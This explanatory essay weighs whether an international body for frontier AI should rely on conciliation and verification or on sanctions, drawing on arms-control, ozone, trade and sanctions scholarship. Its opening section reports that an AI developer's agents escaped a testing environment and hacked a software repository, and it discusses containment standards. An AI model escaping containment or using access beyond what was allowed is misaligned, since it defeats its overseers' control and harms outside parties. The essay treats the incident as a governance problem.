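# Should an international AI body prevent harm or punish it? Conciliation, verification and sanctions compared

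## What does it mean for an AI body to prevent or to punish?

An international AI body is a proposed organisation through which governments would jointly oversee frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The nearest precedents come from arms control, where international inspectors have checked nuclear material for more than sixty years and chemical plants since 1997. People who want such a body for AI mostly agree that it should keep these systems from doing mass harm, but they disagree about how. Some want it to act early, through talks, common standards and inspection. Others trust penalties more, and would punish whoever builds or runs a system that does damage.

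The disagreement became public on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which extra duties or restrictions begin. A model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help might cross one. Anews reported that Støre compared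 the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought a worldwide agreement would be far too slow. In a wire report on the Swiss site cash.ch, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to avert danger but said that politicians were losing control of companies and mistakenly thought they were losing control of a technology. An agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. The European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws, both European law and laws against hacking. He argued that the recklessness would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

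Reports differ on how many governments support the Call. The launch text has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The list stayed open, so some of those countries may have signed since. The latest figure, in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), is more than 30 political leaders by 30 October.

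The leaders' wording is also softer than some of the coverage. Stanciuc described a body that would "verify compliance", and cash.ch described one that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The leaders wrote only of "enabling" verification, which a body could do by supplying test methods for others to use in inspections. They did not call the standards binding. Their request about testing does use the word "mandatory", but it is addressed to companies and doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any global testing regime, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out.

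### Where in a model's life a body could act

An international AI body with the right powers could step in at any of several points before harm occurs. The first is the purchase of compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. The others come as a frontier model passes from one party to another before the public can use it.

| Stage | What happens | What a body could do |
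|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | A developer acquires or rents compute | Keep a register of very large purchases |
| Training | The developer runs the chips for weeks or months to produce the model | Ask for advance notice, or set conditions for going ahead |
| Testing | Staff and outsiders measure what the model can do | Send evaluators, and set rules for keeping the model contained |
| Internal use | The company puts the model to work on its own code and research | Ask for reports on how it uses and secures the model |
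| Release | Customers get access, or anyone can download the model | Delay or refuse clearance |
| Use | People and companies run the model | Collect incident reports, or seek a withdrawal |
| Harm | Somebody suffers damage | Investigate, establish responsibility, seek a penalty |

A body that acts early has more options but less evidence. At the chip stage, nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do, and the amount of compute is only a rough guide. By the time of release, testers may have found a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously. But if the developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall the copies. A body that waits for harm has the best evidence, but for some harms it is then too late to do much.

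The stages do not always come in this order, either. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the events that led up to the Call included OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The harm came during testing, which the signatories want companies to do before deployment, so a rule that begins at release would have missed it. In October, about 400 scientists drew that lesson in an open letter, summarised in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and for developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first. Because harm can come before release, "harmful deployment" needs to mean the release or use of an AI system that causes or threatens serious harm,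 whether or not the public ever had access to it.

### Four jobs that people run together

Any international AI body has to write rules, or at least agree on common standards, before it can do much else. After that there are four jobs, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a group of states has promised that no company on their territory will release a model able to give real help with a biological weapon, and one government suspects that a company in a neighbouring state has just released one.

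The mildest thing a body can do is convene a meeting between the two governments. In conciliation, it also looks into the facts, hears both sides and proposes a settlement that neither has to accept. Quite a few suspicions could be resolved at this stage. For example, the two governments may have used different tests, or the neighbour may not have known that the promise covered updates to an older model.

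Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. Inspectors might run their own tests on a company's model, read the company's records and interview its engineers. They then report facts, such as how many questions the model answered correctly, under what conditions, and whether its safety filters were on.

Somebody then has to judge whether those facts amount to a breach. This is a separate job, although people often treat it as part of establishing the facts. The promise was about "real help", and a test score can't determine what counts as real help. The scientists who ran the test have no particular authority to decide it either. Governments tend to keep this decision for themselves or, more rarely, hand it to a court.

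The last step is the response. It can be mild, such as technical advice or a deadline for fixing the problem. It can also be a sanction, which is a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, trade restrictions, loss of voting rights, prosecution or, in the extreme case, the use of force. The nuclear system splits the work between inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who collect the evidence, a board of governments, which judges it, and the UN Security Council, which can order penalties.

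Compared with this list, the Call covers standards, some form of verification, and convening, but not judging a breach or responding to one. States would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, which can happen without the developer breaking any rule. The Call therefore treats the trigger as something like a warning of danger, whereas Spielkamp starts from an act for which somebody is to blame.

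The UN already does a little of this work. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* quotes one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, calling it the UN's first platform for discussing the subject. On the day of the Call, the Panel released a brief on the loss of human control, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both the Call and the brief, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The Panel assesses the state of the science but cannot verify that a particular company has kept its word, because it has no right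 to enter a laboratory and check. Neither body can punish anyone.

### Who would pay, and who has agreed to it

A penalty can target a state, a company or a person. A state can lose trade or its rights inside an organisation, a company can pay a fine or lose access to a market, and a person can go to prison. The choice of target matters because the people who bear the penalty may have had little say in the act. Trade cuts against a country fall on exporters who never touched an AI model, and shareholders bear a company's fine. A prison term reaches the executive who made the decision, but only if prosecutors can prove who that was and the executive is somewhere they can make an arrest. Every kind of penalty depends on attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for a harmful act.

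International organisations mostly deal with the first of these targets, states, and only with those that have agreed to it. A treaty creates no duties for a country that stays out. Even over its members, an organisation has only the powers they gave it in its founding treaty, plus whatever it needs to carry them out. The International Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in 1996, when the World Health Organization asked whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court declined to answer, reasoning that the members had set up the organisation to deal with health and that the legality of weapons lay outside that task. Under the same rule, an AI body whose members had given it only the job of setting standards could not decide for itself to start fining people.

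The Security Council is the main exception. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including one that objects. But members accepted that when they joined, and five of them hold a veto. Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's other co-chair, told Kawamori that nearly all the frontier developers are in two of those five, the United States and China. So the Council's power to bind objecting states is weakest in the countries where an AI body would most need it. According to Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

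Companies and people usually come under national law. A treaty can reach them indirectly if its members promise to pass and apply their own criminal laws. A government can also act without a treaty against a foreign company that sells to its citizens, because it controls its own market. AlgorithmWatch's proposal relies on this power, so it needs no new international body and requires consent only from the governments that would bring the cases.

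### A question of weight and order

Prevention and punishment therefore overlap. Spielkamp wants the threat of prison because he expects it to change what executives do beforehand, which is prevention by deterrence. Penalties can also come before any harm. Drivers can be fined for speeding without having crashed, and a regulator could likewise fine a company for skipping a safety test on a model that never hurt anyone. When a duty begins and what happens to those who ignore it are separate decisions.

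Few of the people in this argument want only one of the four jobs done. AlgorithmWatch wants European law enforced, including the AI Act, under which developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks in advance or face fines. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, CNA reported. A week before the Call, Spielkamp (2026) argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (roughly, "AI is not a natural event") that OpenAI's staff, including its chief executive Sam Altman, should face the risk of jail over the Hugging Face break-in. He too made the nuclear comparison, writing that nobody blames the weapons for a near-disaster and that people built mechanisms of control to prevent a nuclear war. That is a good argument for holding humans responsible, and it is also quite compatible with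 Støre's inspectors.

The two camps disagree about whether an AI body should rely mainly on prevention or punishment, and about which should come first. The dispute resumed in November, when President Macron of France gathered governments and companies behind a second text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Finnish-Norwegian initiative and commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the developers pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The communiqué has no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the result lacked means of enforcement.

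Giving the body power to punish can interfere with its work to prevent harm. Both Calls depend on companies reporting their own accidents, and a company that expects to be prosecuted for what it reports has a reason to keep quiet. American aviation has faced this problem since the 1970s, and its regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. But if companies face no consequences for hiding incidents, only those that report honestly suffer embarrassment.

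AlgorithmWatch's best point is about speed. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, answers it with two bodies that governments set up in a hurry: the International Energy Agency, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. These examples show that years of delay are not inevitable, but they are less encouraging for an inspectorate, since both bodies began as small groups of friendly governments and neither had to send inspectors into a rival's most valuable laboratories. Prosecution, however, is quick only if someone is willing to prosecute. In mid-September, Spielkamp complained that the United States had some of the harshest hacking laws in the world and apparently no plan to use them against OpenAI. A treaty would meet the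 same reluctance from more governments.

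## Do states keep agreements because they fear penalties?

If governments are as reluctant to punish as Spielkamp complained, an AI treaty can work only if its members mostly keep their promises for reasons other than fear of penalties. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether states do. Supporters of the managerial view attribute most breaches to unclear rules or weak capacity, and consider help and talks the best response. Supporters of the enforcement view think states keep a demanding agreement only if cheating would leave them worse off.

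### The case for help and talks

Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the best-known statement of the managerial view in *On Compliance*. They acknowledge that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, which they argue is more useful than assuming that states cheat whenever they would benefit.

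Part of their argument is about how governments work. Officials have little time and don't constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade everyone else. States also choose what they sign. Before a big negotiation, a dozen or more agencies may fight over the national position, and the talks themselves can take years, so the final text usually suits the people who have to follow it. Finally, governments feel bound by law, or at least expect others to be. A new Soviet missile defence system would have brought an American military response if there had been no 1972 treaty limiting such systems, but with the treaty in force, building one would have badly damaged relations in every area.

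Chayes and Chayes think deliberate cheating is the less common cause of breaches. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or administration to do what it promised, or circumstances have changed since it signed. Punishment does little about these problems, and sanctions are, in their words, "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, better procedures for disputes, and openness about what each party is doing. They would accept some breaches as long as overall compliance stays high enough to protect what the treaty is for.

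An agreement can fail even when states comply with it, whether or not they fear penalties. The members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if every developer met a safety standard that was too weak.

### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the procedure closest to this advice. Its members set up a committee of ten governments in the early 1990s to deal with breaches. Any member can bring a case, including against itself. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and reports to the full meeting of members, which can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the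 chemicals with other members.

In May 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for industrial countries to stop producing CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russian factories had no money to convert. In December the members backed international funding for a late phase-out, on condition that Russia report on its progress. Over Russia's objections, they also limited its CFC exports largely to a few other former Soviet republics. Foreign donors later paid the producers to close, and Russian CFC production ended in December 2000, five years late.

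It is hard to say how much the export limits contributed. Money probably mattered most, since the lack of it had caused the problem. But smuggled CFCs fetched good prices in Western countries that had stopped making them, so without the limits Russia would have had a reason to delay ending production. The treaty also barred members from trading the chemicals with non-members, so leaving would have been expensive.

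The case also suited the method unusually well, because Russia was short of cash and reported itself. A government that broke an AI agreement to get ahead of a rival would have good reason to hide it, and technical assistance would not address its motive.

### What high compliance can hide

Supporters of enforcement don't dispute that states usually comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, compare the managerial argument to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts, finds very few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a low rate of violation may only show that the treaties require little.

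Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need heavier penalties. They measure depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs if left alone. The two countries agree to cut tariffs by the same amount, and if one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a fixed number of periods. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. With a punishment that never ends, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the assumed payoffs and 5 percent interest rate, but the finding that deeper cuts need heavier penalties depends little on such assumptions.

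The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is more mixed. Several Cold War arms agreements were indeed shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building, and the follow-up treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required much more, and states cheated on it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to attribute to vague drafting. However, the agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was by then becoming a different country, so a comparison with its earlier plans exaggerates how much the treaties changed. That may be right, but answers of this kind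 make a theory difficult to test.

They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who found that countries would have made most of the early cuts in CFCs anyway. This is a fair criticism of the original text, which called for industrial countries to halve their use, but a weaker one of the complete phase-out that members adopted later and that Russia struggled with. By then the treaty had both a fund to help poorer members and the trade restrictions, so neither camp can claim the phase-out as evidence for its view alone.

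Oil tankers make a better test, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit by factors of three to thirty. Then governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were costly and took up cargo space. The managerial explanation is that an inspector can see a tank in port, whereas nobody sees a discharge at night in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are surely needed, because the new rule let inspectors check a ship before it discharged any oil, and also carried a penalty that was easy to impose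 and required no diplomatic negotiation.

Trade followed a similar course. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they made this authorisation nearly automatic. Downs and colleagues take this as a sign that states themselves think deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

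They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they argue that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose, whereas governments do know how to write a penalty clause. They add that a treaty may be unable to have both many members and demanding rules, because governments will vote for weak penalties if they expect to break a rule often. That possibility should worry anyone who wants an AI body to be both universal and strict.

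### After detection

A generation earlier, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had argued more bluntly that detection alone deters nobody. Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and nearly all the argument was about whether instruments could detect a secret test. Iklé (1960) objected in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that a government tempted to cheat will also ask what happens to it when it is caught, and whether that outweighs the gain. His January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* was titled "After Detection—What?"

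*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's rather gloomy answers. Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. He thought the injured country might tolerate a violation to protect policies it cared about more. Economic sanctions would influence cautious violators more than reckless ones. He distinguished military responses that merely restore the balance that existed before the treaty from those that leave the violator worse off. If the worst outcome is a return to the starting point, a state risks nothing by cheating, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the other side must be visibly ready to spend more on arms and risk a new arms race.

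Forty years later, Roberts found that treaties had acquired much better means of handling breaches. But he also found that the shift from two-party to many-party agreements had created a difficulty that Iklé hardly discussed. When two rivals sign a treaty, each side's cheating threatens the other, but most members of a 150-member treaty are in no danger from any particular cheat. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq. Evidence was also a problem because many allies had come to distrust American accusations, though Roberts suspects that some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

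### How large a penalty has to be

Iklé's point can be put in numbers. Suppose that cheating is worth 100 to a government, in whatever units it uses to weigh such things. Inspectors catch it with probability *p*. If they catch it before it finishes, it loses the 100 and also pays a penalty *S*. If they don't catch it, it keeps the 100. Cheating is a bad bet when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain:

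*pS* > (1 − *p*) × 100

When inspectors catch eight cheats out of ten, the expected gain is 20, so *S* has to be above 25. When they catch two out of ten, the expected gain is 80 and *S* has to be above 400.

Now suppose that cheating is discovered only after the government has gained from it, and nobody can take the gain back. The government keeps its 100 whether or not it is caught, so the expected penalty, *pS*, must exceed 100 to deter it. The penalty itself must exceed 125 at the higher detection rate and 500 at the lower one.

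These figures hold only if governments impose the penalty every time inspectors find a violation. If they impose it only half the time, each figure doubles.

| When the cheat is caught | Does the penalty follow? | Needed if *p* = 0.8 | Needed if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finishing, and loses the gain | Always | more than 25 | more than 400 |
| Before finishing, and loses the gain | Half the time | more than 50 | more than 800 |
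| Afterwards, and keeps the gain | Always | more than 125 | more than 500 |
| Afterwards, and keeps the gain | Half the time | more than 250 | more than 1,000 |

Better detection helps most when it comes early. Raising the detection rate from two in ten violations to eight in ten cuts the penalty needed to deter cheating by a factor of sixteen if inspectors can stop the violation in time, but only by a factor of four if they arrive afterwards. The worst case in the table is also fairly realistic. It requires a penalty ten times the value of the violation, which is a lot to ask of governments that trade with the offender.

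If *S* is zero, a state caught cheating early loses only what it hoped to gain, so the expected value of cheating is positive for any *p* below 1. But this assumes that cheating costs nothing to attempt. If a secret programme costs 30 to run and inspectors stop eight in ten, the expected gain of 20 doesn't cover the cost, and detection deters cheating without any penalty. This is roughly why Chayes and Chayes put so much faith in openness. If inspectors stop only two in ten, the expected net gain is 50, and the penalty would have to exceed 250 to deter cheating.

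The model leaves out honest mistakes and false accusations, although heavy penalties make both more serious. It treats the size of a penalty and the chance of anyone imposing it as separate, but in practice a very severe threat is less believable because it also hurts whoever carries it out. It omits reputation, habit and the sense of obligation, which make up most of the managerial case, and it treats a government as a single person with a single set of interests. It also counts only the cheat's gain and not the victims' loss. A penalty that makes the offender expect to end up slightly worse off by cheating may be far too little reassurance if a single violation could kill a million people.

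### When the offender cannot pay

The calculation also assumes that *S* can be as large as needed. Often it can't, and the economics of accident law has a well-developed account of what to do then. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gives four considerations for deciding when a society should let people act and make them pay for any damage, and when it should impose safety rules beforehand.

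The choice between liability and rules depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If the company understands it better than any official could, liability works better, because the threat of damages leads the company to use what it knows. Rules work better if the authority knows more. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, since courts deal only with the cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everybody.

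The remaining two favour rules. The harm may exceed what the offender can pay, or the offender may never be sued, perhaps because the damage is spread over many victims or nobody can trace its source. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society would want the company to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

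A bigger fine doesn't help with this, because the company is already bankrupt at $1 billion. Prison is one way around that limit, which supports AlgorithmWatch's proposal, although prison terms also have a maximum. A safety rule that applies before an accident avoids the problem, if the authority can tell whether companies are following it.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two formally. In this model, regulators set the wrong standard because they know too little, and liability is too weak because some offenders escape or can't pay. Either can be better on its own, depending on the case, but using both is generally better than using just one.

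Shavell's offenders live under a court that can seize their property. Governments mostly don't, so offenders are much more likely to escape a suit between states than within one. States are richer than companies but harder to collect from. If anything, Shavell's conditions support setting rules in advance more strongly at the international level. They don't cover how to get a government to accept the rules, or the inspectors who would check compliance.

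### When inspection exposes too much

If there is a limit to how severe penalties can be, the natural response is to improve detection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that detection is limited too, and that this explains why states spend so much on weapons they would all be better off without.

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to make sure it doesn't. The first can agree not to arm in return for a better settlement of their dispute. The watching state can check using satellites and spies, or the first can let inspectors in. The more the inspectors see, the sooner they would notice cheating, but they also see other things, such as where the air defences are weak or which officers are unhappy. The watching state could then use what it has learned and attack or start arming itself.

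A deal therefore needs enough inspection to make secret arming not worth the risk, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If deterring secret arming takes more inspection than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race. A large temptation to cheat therefore prevents an agreement only when inspectors would also unavoidably see secrets.

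They support this with three sets of cases. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use their access to organise a coup. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that France needed as reassurance about Germany, and the great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. These three sets of arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. These governments had other reasons to distrust each other, and a historian could probably explain some of the failures without the trade-off.

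The trade-off is mildest for things that are large, slow to build, few in number and kept away from other secrets. It is worse for things that are small, quick to make and hard to tell from civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman give warships and cyber weapons as examples of the two extremes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find that two features of technologies with both civilian and military uses worsen the trade-off. The military version may be hard to distinguish from the civilian one, so inspectors have to look closely. The technology may also be used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that a close inspection reveals a lot of unrelated information. Better instruments don't automatically help, because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, small satellites and AI can make it easier both to monitor an agreement and to spy under cover of one.

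Inspectors may be able to get around this by learning as much from less access, for instance with sealed instruments that give only a yes or no. The model doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that an AI body that simply demanded more access could make an agreement less likely.

### What the treaties themselves provide

Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) is the broadest study of what treaties contain. It examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Because the sample is random, it includes the many routine agreements that scholars normally ignore. Only about half of the agreements have any procedure for settling disputes. Provisions for monitoring are more common than provisions for punishment, which appear in a minority.

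Koremenos also finds that punishment clauses are more likely when members have a strong incentive to cheat while the others comply, and less likely when the problem is mostly one of agreeing on a common standard. This is what one would expect if governments put penalties where they think they need them. The many agreements without such clauses are therefore weaker support for the managerial view than they first appear. A missing clause also doesn't prove that there is no penalty, since powerful states can retaliate without one and may prefer not to put the threat in writing.

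Monitoring takes different forms too. In comparing how treaties gather information, Dai contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has routine and special inspections, with human rights treaties, whose organisations have no comparable inspections. A count of "monitoring clauses" therefore groups inspectors' visits with reports that governments write about themselves.

Counting clauses doesn't show whether the treaties changed anything. Comparing members with non-members can mislead because of a selection effect, meaning that the countries that join already differ from the others in ways that affect whether they comply. Countries that never wanted a weapon are the most willing to sign a treaty against it, and their compliance then makes the treaty look effective. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein made this argument about an International Monetary Fund rule against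 restrictions on foreign payments. Countries that accepted the rule mostly kept to it, but she found that much of the difference between them and other countries came from which countries had chosen to accept it. Other researchers matched those countries with similar ones that had stayed out and still found that the rule had some effect, though a smaller one than the simple comparison suggested.

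### How often sanctions work

Studies of sanctions usually start with a database that researchers in Washington have kept since the early 1980s. Its third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 case studies from the First World War to 2000 and finds that sanctions achieved their foreign policy aims in about a third of them. The researchers graded each case from 1 to 4 on how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two grades multiplied to 9 or more. The success rate was highest for modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner (about half), and lowest for stopping military adventures (about a fifth).

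These are scholars' judgements from reading histories, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer says he and his colleagues applied "tolerant standards" in a later count, which judged a third of 224 episodes successful. His co-author, Elliott, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases differ greatly and that the statistical models explain only a small part of the variation.

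Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the previous edition case by case. He accepted five of its 40 listed successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. In 18 of the others, he argued, force had directly or indirectly settled the matter. In eight he found no evidence that the target had given in. Six fell outside his definition of economic sanctions, which excludes trade disputes, and three were unclear. He explained the failures by nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's cause, and by the ability of modern governments to find substitutes or shift the burden onto their opponents.

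The two counts are so far apart partly because Hufbauer and his co-authors ask whether sanctions made a real contribution to the outcome, even alongside other pressure, while Pape asks whether sanctions achieved it by themselves. An AI body would have no army, so Pape's question is more relevant when the body demands that a major power give up something it thinks vital. His question is less relevant to a dispute over a company's access to a market. Pape set trade disputes aside and said that economic pressure can be useful in them.

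Both counts may also miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. A government that can't withstand sanctions will usually give in when threatened, while one that holds out until they are imposed has probably already decided it can bear them. A list made up mainly of imposed sanctions therefore overrepresents governments that were unlikely to give in, and makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

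To correct for this, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi built a database of 1,412 episodes that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. They describe it in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (2014). Research on threats has generally found that they win concessions more often than sanctions already in force. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that threats would work as well on larger issues, since many of the episodes are trade disputes with modest demands. Governments may also make threats mainly when they expect to win. The count is also uncertain, because private threats between ambassadors may leave no record, and Early and Cilizoglu (2020) note in a survey of the research that it can be hard to tell when an episode of coercion begins.

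### Deterrence before a programme starts

The selection effect starts even earlier, when governments decide whether to begin a weapons programme. Suppose ten governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme, and a large trading partner promises to sanction any that starts one. Eight depend on that partner and drop the idea. The other two, which don't depend on it, go ahead and continue even after the partner sanctions them. A database of sanctions would record only the two failures, although the threat stopped eight of the ten programmes.

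Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred some countries from seeking nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against countries seeking these weapons much more predictable. Miller analysed data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions. After the change, sanctions were ineffective against programmes already under way, but countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start one. Most countries that did start one were isolated regimes with little to lose. Miller also studied the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, two dependent countries that gave up their efforts under American pressure.

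Nobody can observe a programme that a government never began, so the finding rests on comparing countries that differ in other ways too. Countries close to the United States also have its military protection, so they may have less need for a bomb. The timing still supports Miller, because these countries already depended on the United States before the 1970s, when the penalty became predictable.

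The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only a few years before those laws, and could account for some of the same decline. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Because peaceable countries are more likely to sign, Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments generally. After this adjustment, members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. The method can correct only for inclinations that show up in a signing record, but a government that signs nearly every treaty may still want one particular weapon. The result also does not separate the effect of inspection from that of penalties, or from the reassurance that neighbours have made the same promise.

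Miller's result is the best evidence for the enforcement view, because a credible penalty, announced in advance, seems to have changed what governments did before they broke any rule. But the result depends on an imbalance of power, since the countries that gave way relied on the United States, which had little to fear from them in return. With frontier AI, the United States is one of the two countries that the rules would most need to bind.

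## What did the League of Nations prevent, and what did it fail to punish?

In 1919 the founders of the League of Nations, the first worldwide organisation for keeping the peace, tried to create a penalty that would deter strong countries as well as weak ones. The victors of the First World War wrote the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, at the Paris peace conference. Members promised to bring their disputes to the League before fighting over them, and to cut off trade with any member that went to war without doing so. Every member had a vote in the Assembly, but a smaller Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, handled most disputes. The United States never joined, although President Woodrow Wilson had been the League's most prominent champion.

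### The two halves of the Covenant

Articles 11 to 15 dealt with disputes before they became wars (League of Nations, 1938). Article 11 made any war or threat of war a concern of every member, and any member could require the Council to meet at once. Article 12 required members to take a serious dispute to arbitrators, a court or the Council, and then wait three months after the result before going to war. The Council had up to six months to report, so a government that followed the rules might have to wait nine months before going to war. Article 13 covered disputes suited to a judge, such as those over the meaning of a treaty.

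Disputes that weren't submitted to arbitration or a court went to the Council under Article 15. The Council tried to broker a settlement and, if that failed, published a report with recommendations. If every Council member outside the dispute agreed with the report, no League member could lawfully attack a party that complied with it. If they didn't all agree, members could take whatever action they thought right, including war, once three months had passed since the report, so the Covenant delayed some wars without banning them.

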